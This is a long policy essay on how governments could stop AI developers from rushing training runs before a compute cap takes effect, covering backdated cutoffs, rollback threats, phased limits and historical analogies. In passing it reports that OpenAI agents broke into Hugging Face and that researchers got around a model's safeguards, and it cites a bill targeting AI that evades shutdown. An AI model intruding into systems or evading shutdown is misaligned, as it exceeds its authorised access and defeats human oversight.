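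This suggests keeping the time between the first serious talks and the control date as short as possible. Governments could also choose a date before the rumour, as the European Union did with deforestation, since nobody can hurry to meet a deadline that has already passed. But the start of the rumour of a compute cap is hard to date. Campaigners have published draft treaties since 2023, and Congress has had a bill since September 2026. A cutoff at the beginning of 2023 would deny an exemption to nearly every known model above 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4, the first of them, would be exempt because OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, according to the model's system card. For a cap at that level, this cutoff would be close to a full rollback.

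### Fair notice

One objection to a backdated cutoff is that people should be able to find out what the law is before they act. Queensland's government conceded in 2003 that its backdated freeze might conflict with the state's principles of legislation. The objection was stronger in 2016, because that year's bill could have made clearing an offence after it had been done. Mondaq's *Stop! Changes to vegetation management in Queensland may affect you* warned landowners that they might face penalties for clearing while the bill was before Parliament, and that ignorance of the bill would be no defence. The Rule of Law Institute of Australia also raised concerns about the bill's retrospective effect.

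An early cutoff could deny an exemption to models trained after it, barring their future use without punishing companies for training runs that were legal at the time. The US Constitution prohibits retroactive criminal punishment, but courts have been more tolerant of other backdated laws. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), for example, the Supreme Court upheld a tax change that Congress had backdated by more than a year. Withholding an exemption would have a better chance in court than making past training a crime, although the developer could still lose an investment worth billions.

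The announcement date is easier to defend than an earlier one because it is fairer. A developer that starts a run the day after the announcement knows the risk and can cancel the run or accept that the model may have a short life, a choice that was not open to a developer that finished its run six months earlier. An earlier date that nobody could have anticipated would be a stronger deterrent. The most defensible earlier date is one that governments had already made public for another purpose, like the 2020 goal for deforestation. No comparable date exists yet for compute, but publishing a control date at the start of talks would create one.

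### What treaty law allows

International law permits a backdated cutoff if the treaty clearly provides for one. The main rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. China is a party to the convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, although American governments have accepted much of it as customary law.

Under Article 28, unless states agree otherwise, a treaty does not bind a state in relation to acts that took place, or situations that ended, before it entered into force for that state. A training run that ended in 2028 is a past act, but a company that still uses the model in 2030 is doing something new, and a treaty can forbid that use without being retroactive. Negotiators who wanted a cutoff on the announcement date would therefore need to write the date into the text and apply it to later use. Scher and colleagues would have to change the exemption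 in their draft, which runs up to entry into force.

Article 18 covers part of the gap period. A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has already consented to be bound has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, as long as its entry into force is not unduly delayed.

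In *Opel Austria v Council* (1997), a European court applied the principle behind this article to a last-minute measure. It annulled a customs duty that the Council of the European Union had imposed on Austrian gearboxes less than two weeks before a trade agreement prohibiting such duties took effect.

A rush to train would be harder to challenge. The duty under Article 18 starts only at signature, which in the earlier timetable comes six months after the announcement. It also applies only to states, whereas private companies carry out most large runs. A government that organised a programme to train dozens of models before the deadline might well violate the article, but one that let a company finish a run probably would not. If the treaty exempted everything trained before entry into force, the government could also argue that the treaty allowed for such models. And a state can end the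 duty by announcing that it will not ratify, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty on the International Criminal Court.

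## The view that models trained in the rush should face withdrawal

A developer that expects to lose a model once the cap takes effect has little reason to hurry its training. A backdated cutoff relies on this, since it deters nobody unless governments later withdraw the models that missed the date. A threat of rollback can also cover models that met it. Miotti's 2023 draft exempts no models, and the naval powers similarly agreed in 1922 to scrap warships they already had.

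In the rush inequality, the threat raises r, the chance of rollback. A full rollback also solves some problems that a cutoff leaves open. It removes the reward for beating the first rumour, because governments would withdraw a model even if its developer had finished it before anyone discussed a cap. Inspectors would only have to show that a model exceeds the limit, not when the developer trained it. And if some developers rushed anyway, their models would not stay in use for years.

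But a full rollback would provoke more opposition. Companies that never hurried would also lose their models, which would give them a reason to lobby against the cap. Successful lobbying would reduce the incentive to hurry only by making the cap less likely. Threatening to withdraw only models finished after the announcement would provoke less opposition. Either threat fails if developers doubt that governments will carry it out.

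### Why a government may not carry out its threat

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained how a threat like this can fail even when the government making it is sincere. They argued that the best plan to announce may no longer be the best one to carry out when the time comes, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

One of their examples is a flood plain on which society would rather have no houses. If people believed that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will want to protect them. So they build the houses, and the government builds the levees. At every stage the government chooses what is best from then on, so it isn't being short-sighted.

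The paper sets this out for two periods. Let x₁ and x₂ be what people do in each period, π₂ the government's policy in the second, and S a measure of how well society does overall. A government that waits until the second period to choose its policy sets π₂ so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

which takes account of everything the policy will change from then on. A government that could commit itself in advance would add another term to the left-hand side before setting it to zero:

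(∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

This term measures how the expected policy affects what people do in the first period. By the second period they have already acted, so the government ignores it. For a compute cap, x₁ is the developer's decision to hurry and π₂ is the severity of the rollback. The term contains all the deterrent value of the threat, and it drops out once the developer has trained the model.

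Suppose, for example, that a government believes a rushed model will do $10 billion more harm than good. Suppose also that withdrawing it would cost $2 billion in disruption, lawsuits and lost business if few people use it, and $20 billion if many do.

| What happens | Result for the government, few users | Result for the government, many users |
|---|---|---|
| The developer does not hurry | 0 | 0 |
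| The developer hurries and the government withdraws the model | −$2bn | −$20bn |
| The developer hurries and the government allows the model | −$10bn | −$10bn |

The government will withdraw a model that has few users, and a developer that foresees this won't hurry. But if the model has many users, the government is better off allowing it. A developer that expects this will hurry, leaving the government $10 billion worse off than if it could have bound itself in advance.

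The objection is weaker when a model is obviously dangerous. If the government estimated the net harm at $50 billion, it would withdraw the model however many people used it. The threat of withdrawal is therefore least credible for models that seem safe, which probably include most of the models developers would expect to train.

Governments do sometimes keep promises of this kind. Kydland and Prescott's other example is patents. Once somebody has invented a product, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, yet few people would recommend abolishing patents after each invention. A government that did so would get fewer inventions the next year. A government would have a similar reason to carry out its first threat if it planned to lower its compute cap several times, but not if it expected to set a single deadline.

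### What stranded power plants suggest about the threat

Economists have studied the same problem with power plants and fuel reserves, which they call stranded assets when a new climate policy makes them worthless before the end of their useful lives. A model that its owner had to withdraw would also be a stranded asset.

Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer (2020), in *All or nothing*, modelled an energy market in which the government sets a carbon tax but also cares about its revenue or about companies that lobby it. Either motive can lead the government to depart from the tax it announced, which strands the assets of investors who relied on the announcement. If investors foresee this, the only time-consistent policies are no carbon tax and a tax so high that nobody invests in fossil energy. Neither strands any assets, because investors avoid investments that the policy would ruin.

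A rollback threat might work in the same way. In the earlier figures, a 0.5 chance of rollback reduced the gain from hurrying but didn't eliminate it. That chance may not be stable. As with a backdated cutoff, the threat is easier to enforce if developers believe it, so the chance of rollback could move towards 0 or 1. Governments would rarely have to carry out a fully credible threat. But this is an analogy with a simplified model of one industry, and governments that fear an AI disaster would have motives that the model leaves out.

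In the model, the lobbying power of those who own land and fossil resources determines which of the two outcomes prevails, while that of the energy companies makes no difference. The closest equivalent to these resource owners in AI may be the owners of chips and data centres, though some developers own these as well. They would lose less than the owners of coal because they could use their chips to run permitted models, so they might resist a rollback less than developers would.

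Resistance is still likely. The Berlin School of Economics, summarising a literature survey by Angelika von Dulong and colleagues, notes that owners of threatened assets resist and obstruct strict climate policies. According to *The Risk of Policy Tipping and Stranded Carbon Assets* (2019), when a government abandons its climate plans, the market value of fossil fuel companies and their investment in exploration rise immediately. If a government softened its rollback threat halfway through the gap period, developers might similarly start new runs at once.

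### Canada's firearms amnesty

Canada has spent more than six years trying to take legally bought guns out of private hands. In May 2020 the government banned many models that it calls assault-style firearms, and it has since extended the ban to about 2,500 types, according to Narcity's *Ottawa extends amnesty for owners of banned firearms*. An amnesty protects existing owners from prosecution until they dispose of their guns. It was due to end in April 2022, but the government kept extending it, eventually to 30 October 2026.

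On 9 June 2026 the government extended it again. Public Safety Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026) gives the new end date as 90 days after the Supreme Court rules on a challenge to the 2020 ban, probably in 2027. The minister said he was acting out of respect for the court and for gun owners. PolySeSouvient, a gun control group, complained that he had given in before anyone had asked for an injunction. In late October, 620 CKRM's *Another extension for Saskatchewan firearms owners* (2026) reported the same end date. When the old deadline arrived, Wilson (2026), in *REMINDER*, told members of a gun owners' group that they could let it pass "without worry".

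The programme has had some success. By June, owners and businesses had declared, handed in or destroyed more than 142,000 firearms. The government offered compensation for a limited time, and anyone who missed it would have to give up their guns for nothing when the amnesty ended. In late October, the minister said the buyback was nearing its end (Dhaliwal, 2026, *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?*). Owners who waited have lost the compensation if the ban survives, but they keep their guns if the court strikes it down.

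Canada's experience is better evidence of how a rollback works in practice than of whether the threat of one deters a rush, because the owners bought their guns before the ban applied to them. Collecting guns is also harder than shutting down models that run on a few companies' servers. But AI developers would have at least as much reason as gun owners to go to court, and a government might let them keep operating their models until the courts ruled. That could take years, during which the models would gain more users.

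Compensation for guns bought before the ban did not encourage people to buy more, but if a government promised to refund the cost of rushed training runs, a developer would risk little by hurrying. The government could avoid this by paying only for models trained before the announcement.

### How the race can shift from training to entrenchment

A developer that takes the threat of withdrawal seriously can still race to train a model, then try to make it too disruptive to withdraw. In the table above, this means moving from the column with few users to the one with many. The developer might cut prices, sign long contracts or build the model into software that hospitals and banks use every day. Developers that had rushed to finish training would then rush to entrench their models before the cap takes effect.

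The US government showed in June 2026 that it could withdraw a widely available model quickly. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an order on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It complied with the order but objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

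The suspension lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and a share of its computing power for testing and research. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, cites Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks.

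The model was therefore withdrawn despite having hundreds of millions of users. But those users had only three days to come to rely on it, and Anthropic's older models remained available. A rollback might come after a year or more of use, and under a low cap it would remove the older models as well. The government said it restored access because of the new safeguards, so it is unclear whether pressure from customers had any influence.

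Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the first customers approved to regain access were a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. A developer that wanted to protect a model from rollback might therefore look for government customers first. Bove also writes that the risk of another shutdown could hinder Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. If investors take that risk seriously, the threat of rollback could make a rushed training run harder to finance.

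A government could also restrict a model to a few approved users. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to do this with GPT-5.6. This is less disruptive than a complete withdrawal because the most important customers keep their access, so the threat is more credible. But the developer also keeps part of the reward for rushing.

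A model is easiest to withdraw before release, when no customers depend on it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted an unreleased model that had taken part, as Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). A government that could not stop the training of large models during the gap period might still be able to stop their release, which would keep them easy to withdraw.

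Publishing a model's weights, the parameters that training produces, would make it harder to withdraw than any number of customers could. Anyone could copy the weights, and no government could collect all the copies, which is one reason Scher and colleagues exempt older models. Developers normally lose much of a model's value by publishing it, because competitors can then offer the same model. But a developer that expects to lose the model anyway gives up little by publishing it. A more credible rollback threat could therefore make publication more likely, especially by companies that don't earn their money by selling access to models.

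Governments could still forbid data centres to host a published model. This would reduce the use of a very large model, since few private users have enough chips to run one, but would not end it. Because publication can't be reversed, a ban on publishing the weights of rushed models would have to start on the day the cap is announced. Even then, a developer could use its model to generate training data for smaller, legal models before the cap takes effect, and withdrawing the original would not undo that.

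### Ways to make the threat credible

Kydland and Prescott's flood example suggests a simpler solution, which is to forbid building houses on the flood plain. For compute, that would mean a temporary ban on large training runs from the day the cap is announced. A government that can impose this ban has little need to threaten withdrawal later. If it can't, it has several ways to make its threat of withdrawal harder to abandon.

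A government could issue licences for large models that expire automatically on the day the cap binds. Officials would then have to act to keep a popular model on the market, rather than to remove it. Customers would know the date in advance and could arrange a replacement, which would make withdrawal less disruptive. But Canada's amnesty also had an end date, and the government moved it. Expiry would be more credible if any extension needed a new vote in the legislature, although a majority that wanted to save a model could still approve one.

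Writing a requirement to withdraw rushed models into the treaty would prevent one government from changing it alone. This works best if the countries have unequal numbers of these models, since the country with fewer would probably refuse an amnesty, whereas two countries with many may both want an amnesty.

The effect of a withdrawal rule also depends on its wording. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action in all circumstances, such as "no flood relief, period", from rules that prescribe different responses to different events. A treaty could require the withdrawal of every rushed model, or only of those that failed a specified safety test. Governments would be more willing to carry out the second rule, because it would spare useful models that seemed safe. But sparing those models would also weaken the deterrent, since a developer confident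 of passing the test would still hurry.

Rival countries could also agree to withdraw their rushed models at the same time. This would address what may be a government's strongest reason to keep a model, the fear that its rival will keep one. Nolan reports that some experts favour a deal like nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides. Verification would be difficult because a developer can delete a model from its servers and keep a copy on a few disks. A court in one country could also easily suspend the rollback, which would give the other country an excuse to keep its own models running.

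A government could back its promise by depositing money with an outside body, which it would forfeit if it allowed the model. In the earlier table, a government with many users to satisfy loses $10 billion by allowing the model and $20 billion by withdrawing it, so a deposit of more than $10 billion would make withdrawal the better choice. A rich country might still forfeit the deposit if it thought the model vital to its security. The deposit would also have to be out of reach of the government's own courts and legislature, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China handing over such a sum.

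Deposits from developers would be easier to collect, and they would discourage a company from secretly running a model after the deadline. But they would not deter a government from granting an amnesty, because the company would then not be in breach and would get its money back.

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would destroy

Under the American bill, a new federal department would supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence, a category that depends on what a model can do and not on when its developer trained it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from early September 2026, defines this as a system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

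By the time Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September, they were describing it more narrowly. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints their press release, which defines a superintelligence as one that exceeds human performance across most domains or is able to destroy or disempower humanity. Under this wording, a model that only equalled human performance might not have to be destroyed.

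The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from systems that fall short of superintelligence. These abilities include evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the bill also targets AI systems that build more advanced versions of themselves and prohibits using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons. New advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

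A developer that trained and released a model above 10²⁵ FLOP before the pause could therefore probably keep it in use, as long as the department found nothing dangerous in it. The penalties for attempting to violate or circumvent the pause include up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, for companies. But a company that finished a run while it was still legal could argue that it had done neither.

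The threat to destroy a superintelligence largely avoids the problem of time inconsistency. A government that believed a system could overthrow it would want to destroy that system if it still could, whatever it had promised earlier. The threat to remove dangerous abilities is less certain to be carried out, because the department might have to damage a product that millions of people relied on, and the developer would dispute the danger, as Anthropic did in June.

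The sponsors distrust promises that nobody can enforce. In a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office lists earlier pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and accuses all three of taking no meaningful steps to honour them. That is unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some training that summer, but the company could decide for itself when to resume.

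For now, the bill can only slightly affect how likely developers think a rollback is. The Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass Congress, and Donald Trump, who could veto it, told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

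## The view that a cap should be phased in gradually

A backdated cutoff and a threat of withdrawal are both meant to make beating the deadline worthless, whereas a phased cap would replace the deadline with several that each matter less. Governments might allow runs of up to 10²⁷ FLOP in the first year, 10²⁶ in the second and 10²⁵ from the third. A developer that missed any one date would then lose less than if the limit had dropped to 10²⁵ overnight.

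Phasing in a cap also gives governments time to build the monitoring that a low cap needs. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, officials would have to move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, verify through the hardware that nobody was using them for forbidden training, and track new chips from the factory. A loose first limit could start before all of this monitoring was ready, because the runs it forbids need very large data centres, which are the easiest to find.

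However, monitoring might not take years to build. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a plan in which American and Chinese inspectors would use AI companies' existing internal monitoring systems to read messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. This would cover the known companies quickly, but it would not find hidden chips.

Phasing in a cap could also win over reluctant governments and companies, which may accept a severe limit three years away that they would reject if it took effect next January.

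The main objection to a gradual phase-in comes from the green paradox, Sinn's argument that policies that tighten over time lead fossil fuel owners to extract sooner. A gradual schedule also lengthens the gap period, because developers can keep training models that a later step will forbid.

### One large drop or three smaller ones

Suppose governments announce a cap early in 2028, and a developer finishes a run of 10²⁸ FLOP on 31 December 2028. The run would take a million H100s about four months. Under a sudden cap, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP takes effect the next day. Under a phased cap, the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP in 2029, 10²⁶ in 2030 and 10²⁵ from 2031. In both cases, models that were legal when trained can stay in use.

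The table shows how many times more computation went into the early model than into the best model a rival could legally train. It adjusts for better algorithms, using the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite.

| Date | Sudden cap | Phased cap, rival starts training on this date | Phased cap, rival trained up to the limit in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2029 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
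| 1 January 2030 | 333 | 33 | 3.3 |
| 1 January 2031 | 111 | 111 | 3.3 |

Phasing cuts the initial advantage of training before the first deadline from a thousandfold to tenfold. But a rival can stay that close only by doing a run of 10²⁷ FLOP during 2029, which the sudden cap would have prevented. A rival that holds back falls further behind with each tenfold drop, and by 2031, after three drops, it is a thousandfold behind, just as it would be under the sudden cap. Every developer therefore has a reason to train up to the limit just before each drop, which could cause three rushes instead of one.

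The figures used earlier for the rush inequality suggest that three steps would be too few to deter anyone. They put the value of an exempt model at $20 billion, the chance of a cap at 0.6 and the cost of hurrying at $3 billion. If three steps divide the $20 billion equally, the expected gain from beating each one is $4 billion, so hurrying still pays. With four steps a developer breaks even, and with five it stops hurrying, provided each rush still costs $3 billion. Each rush might cost less, because the later runs are smaller. Developers would also think the later steps more likely once the first had taken effect. If they put the chance of the next step at 0.9, the expected gain from beating one of three steps rises to $6 billion.

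Whether phasing in a cap is better than imposing it all at once depends mostly on when the sudden cap would have started. If governments could impose a 10²⁵ cap in January 2029, phasing it in gives developers two extra years of large runs. The case for phasing is strongest when governments could agree on looser limits early but not on 10²⁵ before 2031, because the first two steps then prevent runs that would otherwise have gone ahead.

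A loose first limit may also speed up developers' progress toward dangerous capabilities. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that each new model helps its developer build the next one faster, so getting from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous capabilities takes less time than getting from 60% to 80% (the percentages are illustrative, not measured). If that is right, a year with the limit at 10²⁷ would bring developers closer to danger than the number of runs suggests, and would leave governments less time to stop a developer that later broke the rules.

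### The schedules of the ozone treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known phase-down. It limits the yearly production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, beginning with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended it to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that replaced the earlier chemicals but strongly warm the climate. Both set their limits as a percentage of a baseline, the amount a country produced or consumed in certain reference years.

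| Schedule | Reference years | First limit | Later cuts from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, developed countries, 1987 text | 1986 | Freeze in 1989 | 20% in 1993, 50% in 1998 |
| CFCs, developing countries, as later tightened | 1995–1997 | Freeze in 1999 | 50% in 2005, 85% in 2007, 100% in 2010 |
| HFCs, most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 10% cut in 2019 | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034, 85% in 2036 |
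| HFCs, China and most developing countries | 2020–2022 | Freeze in 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040, 80% in 2045 |
| HFCs, India, the Gulf states and a few others | 2024–2026 | Freeze in 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042, 85% in 2047 |

The Montreal Protocol supports the claim that phasing in limits attracts participants. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The loose initial limits did not prevent stricter ones later. Governments decided in 1990 to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000, then in 1992 moved the deadline up to 1996.

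The Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, is fairly weak evidence that a phased compute cap would avoid a rush. The protocol limits how much a country makes each year, and stockpiled refrigerant eventually runs out, but a model trained under a loose limit can serve customers for years after the limit tightens. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas a developer that wants a more capable model has no equally good substitute for a large training run.

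The Kigali Amendment shows how a schedule can reward the activity it is meant to reduce. When governments adopted it in October 2016, the reference years for developed countries had already passed, so those countries could no longer change their output in those years. China and most other developing countries knew more than three years in advance that their output in 2020–2022 would determine their later limits.

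Suppose a country made one extra tonne of an HFC in each of those three years. Its average, and so its baseline, would rise by one tonne. It could then make an extra tonne a year from 2024 to 2028, 0.9 tonnes a year from 2029 to 2034, 0.7 from 2035 to 2039 and 0.5 from 2040 to 2044. By making three extra tonnes in the reference years, the country would be allowed to make 16.4 more by the end of 2044. The amendment only partly limits this effect, by adding a fixed allowance based on a country's use of an older group of refrigerants, the HCFCs.

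Chinese producers also had a reason to compete with one another, because the government divided the national quota among them largely according to what each had made in the reference years. They expanded their factories, and for much of that period they sold R-32, a common refrigerant in home air conditioners, at or below cost. The quotas began in 2024, and by 2025 R-32 cost more than twice as much as in 2023. One would expect companies competing for quota to sell at a loss and recover the money later. But the pandemic had also reduced demand, and the quotas themselves caused part of the price rise, so it is impossible to tell from prices how much of the output was extra. China's official production baseline, about 1.85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, doesn't settle the question either, because it includes the fixed allowance.

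A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on every run has no baseline that developers could inflate by training more beforehand. If governments instead gave each country or company a percentage of its recent training compute, developers would have a reason to keep their chips training throughout the years used to set the baseline, even on models they didn't need. Governments could prevent this by choosing years that had already passed, as the Kigali Amendment did for developed countries.

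### What the staged and paced plans for AI would limit

The best-known gradual plans for AI either set out staged preparations for a sudden cap or limit something other than compute. They do not lower a FLOP limit over time.

An appendix to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lays out six stages of adoption as "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". The first two cover information exchange, advance notice of large training runs, chip tracking, and a joint pledge not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The United States and China negotiate the ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP in the third stage and put it into force in the fourth. The last two deal with making superintelligence safe and then building it.

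The stages of this compute cap phase in the monitoring, but the limit itself takes effect all at once. The stages have no dates, so developers could have years of warning. Advance notice of large runs would at least let both governments see a rush as it happened. The governments could also use the second stage to agree on a cutoff date, well before settling the details of the ban.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause". Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarise it in a newspaper article, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Governments would phase out the old chips as the supply of new ones grew.

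Holliday says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the pause might last ten years. Frontier training would stop during that time, and only the chips would be replaced gradually. Fithian adds that governments would have to control existing chips in the meantime. He thinks cheating on the necessary scale would be difficult, since training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months.

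The plan sets no FLOP limit, but a developer would still have a reason to finish a model before the pause. The English version of the article in Mint concedes that the leading developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators prevented it. A ten-year monopoly would make an exempt model very valuable. Some of the new chips might also have an approved model's weights built into them. Withdrawing that model would mean scrapping the chips, so it would be harder to withdraw than a model that only had customers depending on it. Governments would therefore need to decide which models qualified before announcing the pause, or set a cutoff date earlier than the announcement.

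Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants to slow development down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier. Under the last, the government could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers this to a compute cap and does not say what the thresholds should be.

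The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could use a much more capable model for safety work but not to improve its next frontier models. A regulator could extend the wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is already testing a 14-day version on itself.

Each model would have its own waiting period, so once the law was in force there would be no common deadline to beat. A developer that finished a model just before the law took effect would avoid only one wait, normally gaining two or three months, whereas a model far above a compute cap could have years of advantage. Those months could still matter a great deal if AI systems were doing most of the research by then. Developers might also avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements, none of which counted as much more capable than the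 last.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with the limits evolving over time. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes a more specific version, in which developers would promise not to cross common limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a "concrete milestone". Pachocki did not give a first limit or a starting date.

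He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the limit would be a minimum. Larger training runs reduce perplexity, but so do better algorithms, which a fixed compute cap does not account for. Perplexity also depends on the test text, which developers would have to agree on and keep out of their training data.

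Rules based on safety are more open to dispute than rules based on a FLOP count. The newsletter thezvi supports Amodei's call for risk assessments but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that an unwilling company could not game. A capability limit that loosens when safety improves would have the same weakness, because the companies that wanted it loosened would produce much of the evidence.

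Compute caps can be loosened in steps as well. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers when governments should raise a strict initial limit on training compute. He recommends a fixed initial period, after which an organisation set up at the start would specify the conditions for safe development. If the limit took effect immediately, developers would have no time to rush, and the prospect of a higher limit later would give them a reason to wait. Finke warns that developers confident of an expiry date could use the remaining time to prepare for larger runs. Governments could then postpone the increase, an option they lack when developers have finished their runs before a limit tightens.

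## How much people hurry before taxes, prices and environmental rules change

All these views assume that developers would hurry to beat a cap, but choosing between them requires knowing how much developers would hurry. If a long gap period led to only one or two extra runs, governments could tolerate it and spend the time on monitoring. If developers did every run their chips allowed, a backdated cutoff or a rollback would be worth a hard political fight. Nobody appears to have measured how far AI developers move their training in response to an expected rule. Economists have measured similar responses to taxes, fuel policies and conservation laws, and their results range from an almost complete change of timing to no detectable change.

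### Telling shifted activity from new activity

When activity rises before a deadline, people may be doing what they would have done later anyway, or something they would otherwise never have done. Researchers tell these apart by looking for a matching dip afterwards. Suppose investors sell 100 buildings a year, and the government announces a tax on sales from next year. They sell 150 this year, 60 next year and 90 every year after that. The lasting fall is 10%, although comparing 150 with 60 would suggest 60%. Of the 50 extra sales before the tax, 30 were brought forward from the following year, when sales were 30 below their later level of 90. The other 20 either came from later years, in numbers too small to notice, or would not have happened without the announcement.

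To measure the dip, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the policy, usually from earlier trends or from a comparison group that the policy doesn't affect.

The simplest version of this test would not work for a compute cap. Training runs above the limit would fall to zero when the cap took effect, whether or not anyone had hurried, so the drop could not be used to measure the rush. An analyst would have to compare training between the cap's announcement and its start with a forecast, or with training by developers in countries outside the treaty.

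Shifting activity ahead of the deadline also does more harm under a cap than under a tax. An investor who sells a building in December instead of January to avoid a tax doesn't change the total number of sales. But a developer who trains a model in December that the cap would have forbidden in January adds a model that would not otherwise exist, so the shifted run does as much harm as an entirely new one.

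### Income and spending before tax rises

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 raised the top US tax rate on long-term capital gains from 20% to 28% from 1 January 1987. President Reagan signed it on 22 October, which left investors ten weeks to sell at the old rate. Americans' realised gains nearly doubled from about $170 billion in 1985 to $330 billion in 1986, then fell to $150 billion in 1987 and $160 billion in 1988. Because sales did not recover in 1988, the higher rate probably discouraged some of them permanently, which makes it harder to tell how much of the fall came from people selling early. Hurrying also cost investors very little, because they could sell shares at a profit and buy them back the next day.

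Executives took income early to avoid the next big tax rise, in 1993, before Congress had passed it. Bill Clinton won the presidential election on 3 November 1992 after promising to raise taxes on the rich. Congress passed the increase the following August and backdated it to 1 January 1993, so it did not apply to income taken between the election and the end of 1992. Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* reports that Michael Eisner, the head of Disney, cashed in almost $200 million of stock options on 30 November 1992 and none in 1993. He alone accounted for more than 2% of the fall in taxable income among the million richest taxpayers.

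In *What Happens When You Tax the Rich?*, the economist Austan Goolsbee (2000) followed the pay of several thousand corporate executives from 1991 to 1995. The top federal income tax rate rose from 31% to 39.6%, so an executive kept 60.4 cents of an extra dollar instead of 69, a fall of about 12%. In the short run, the executives' taxable income fell by an even larger percentage. But Goolsbee found that almost all of this decline came from executives changing when they were paid, rather than from a lasting drop in income.

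Hall and Liebman (2000), in *The Taxation of Executive Compensation*, reproduced this result with their own data but doubted the explanation. They found that much of the unusual cashing-in of options in 1992 came from the rising stock market, which had made options more valuable. They also found no such shifting around either of the two tax reforms of the 1980s. The same doubt would apply to a rush before a compute cap, because the largest training runs already grow every year without a deadline. Record runs between the cap's announcement and its start would not by themselves show that the cap had caused them.

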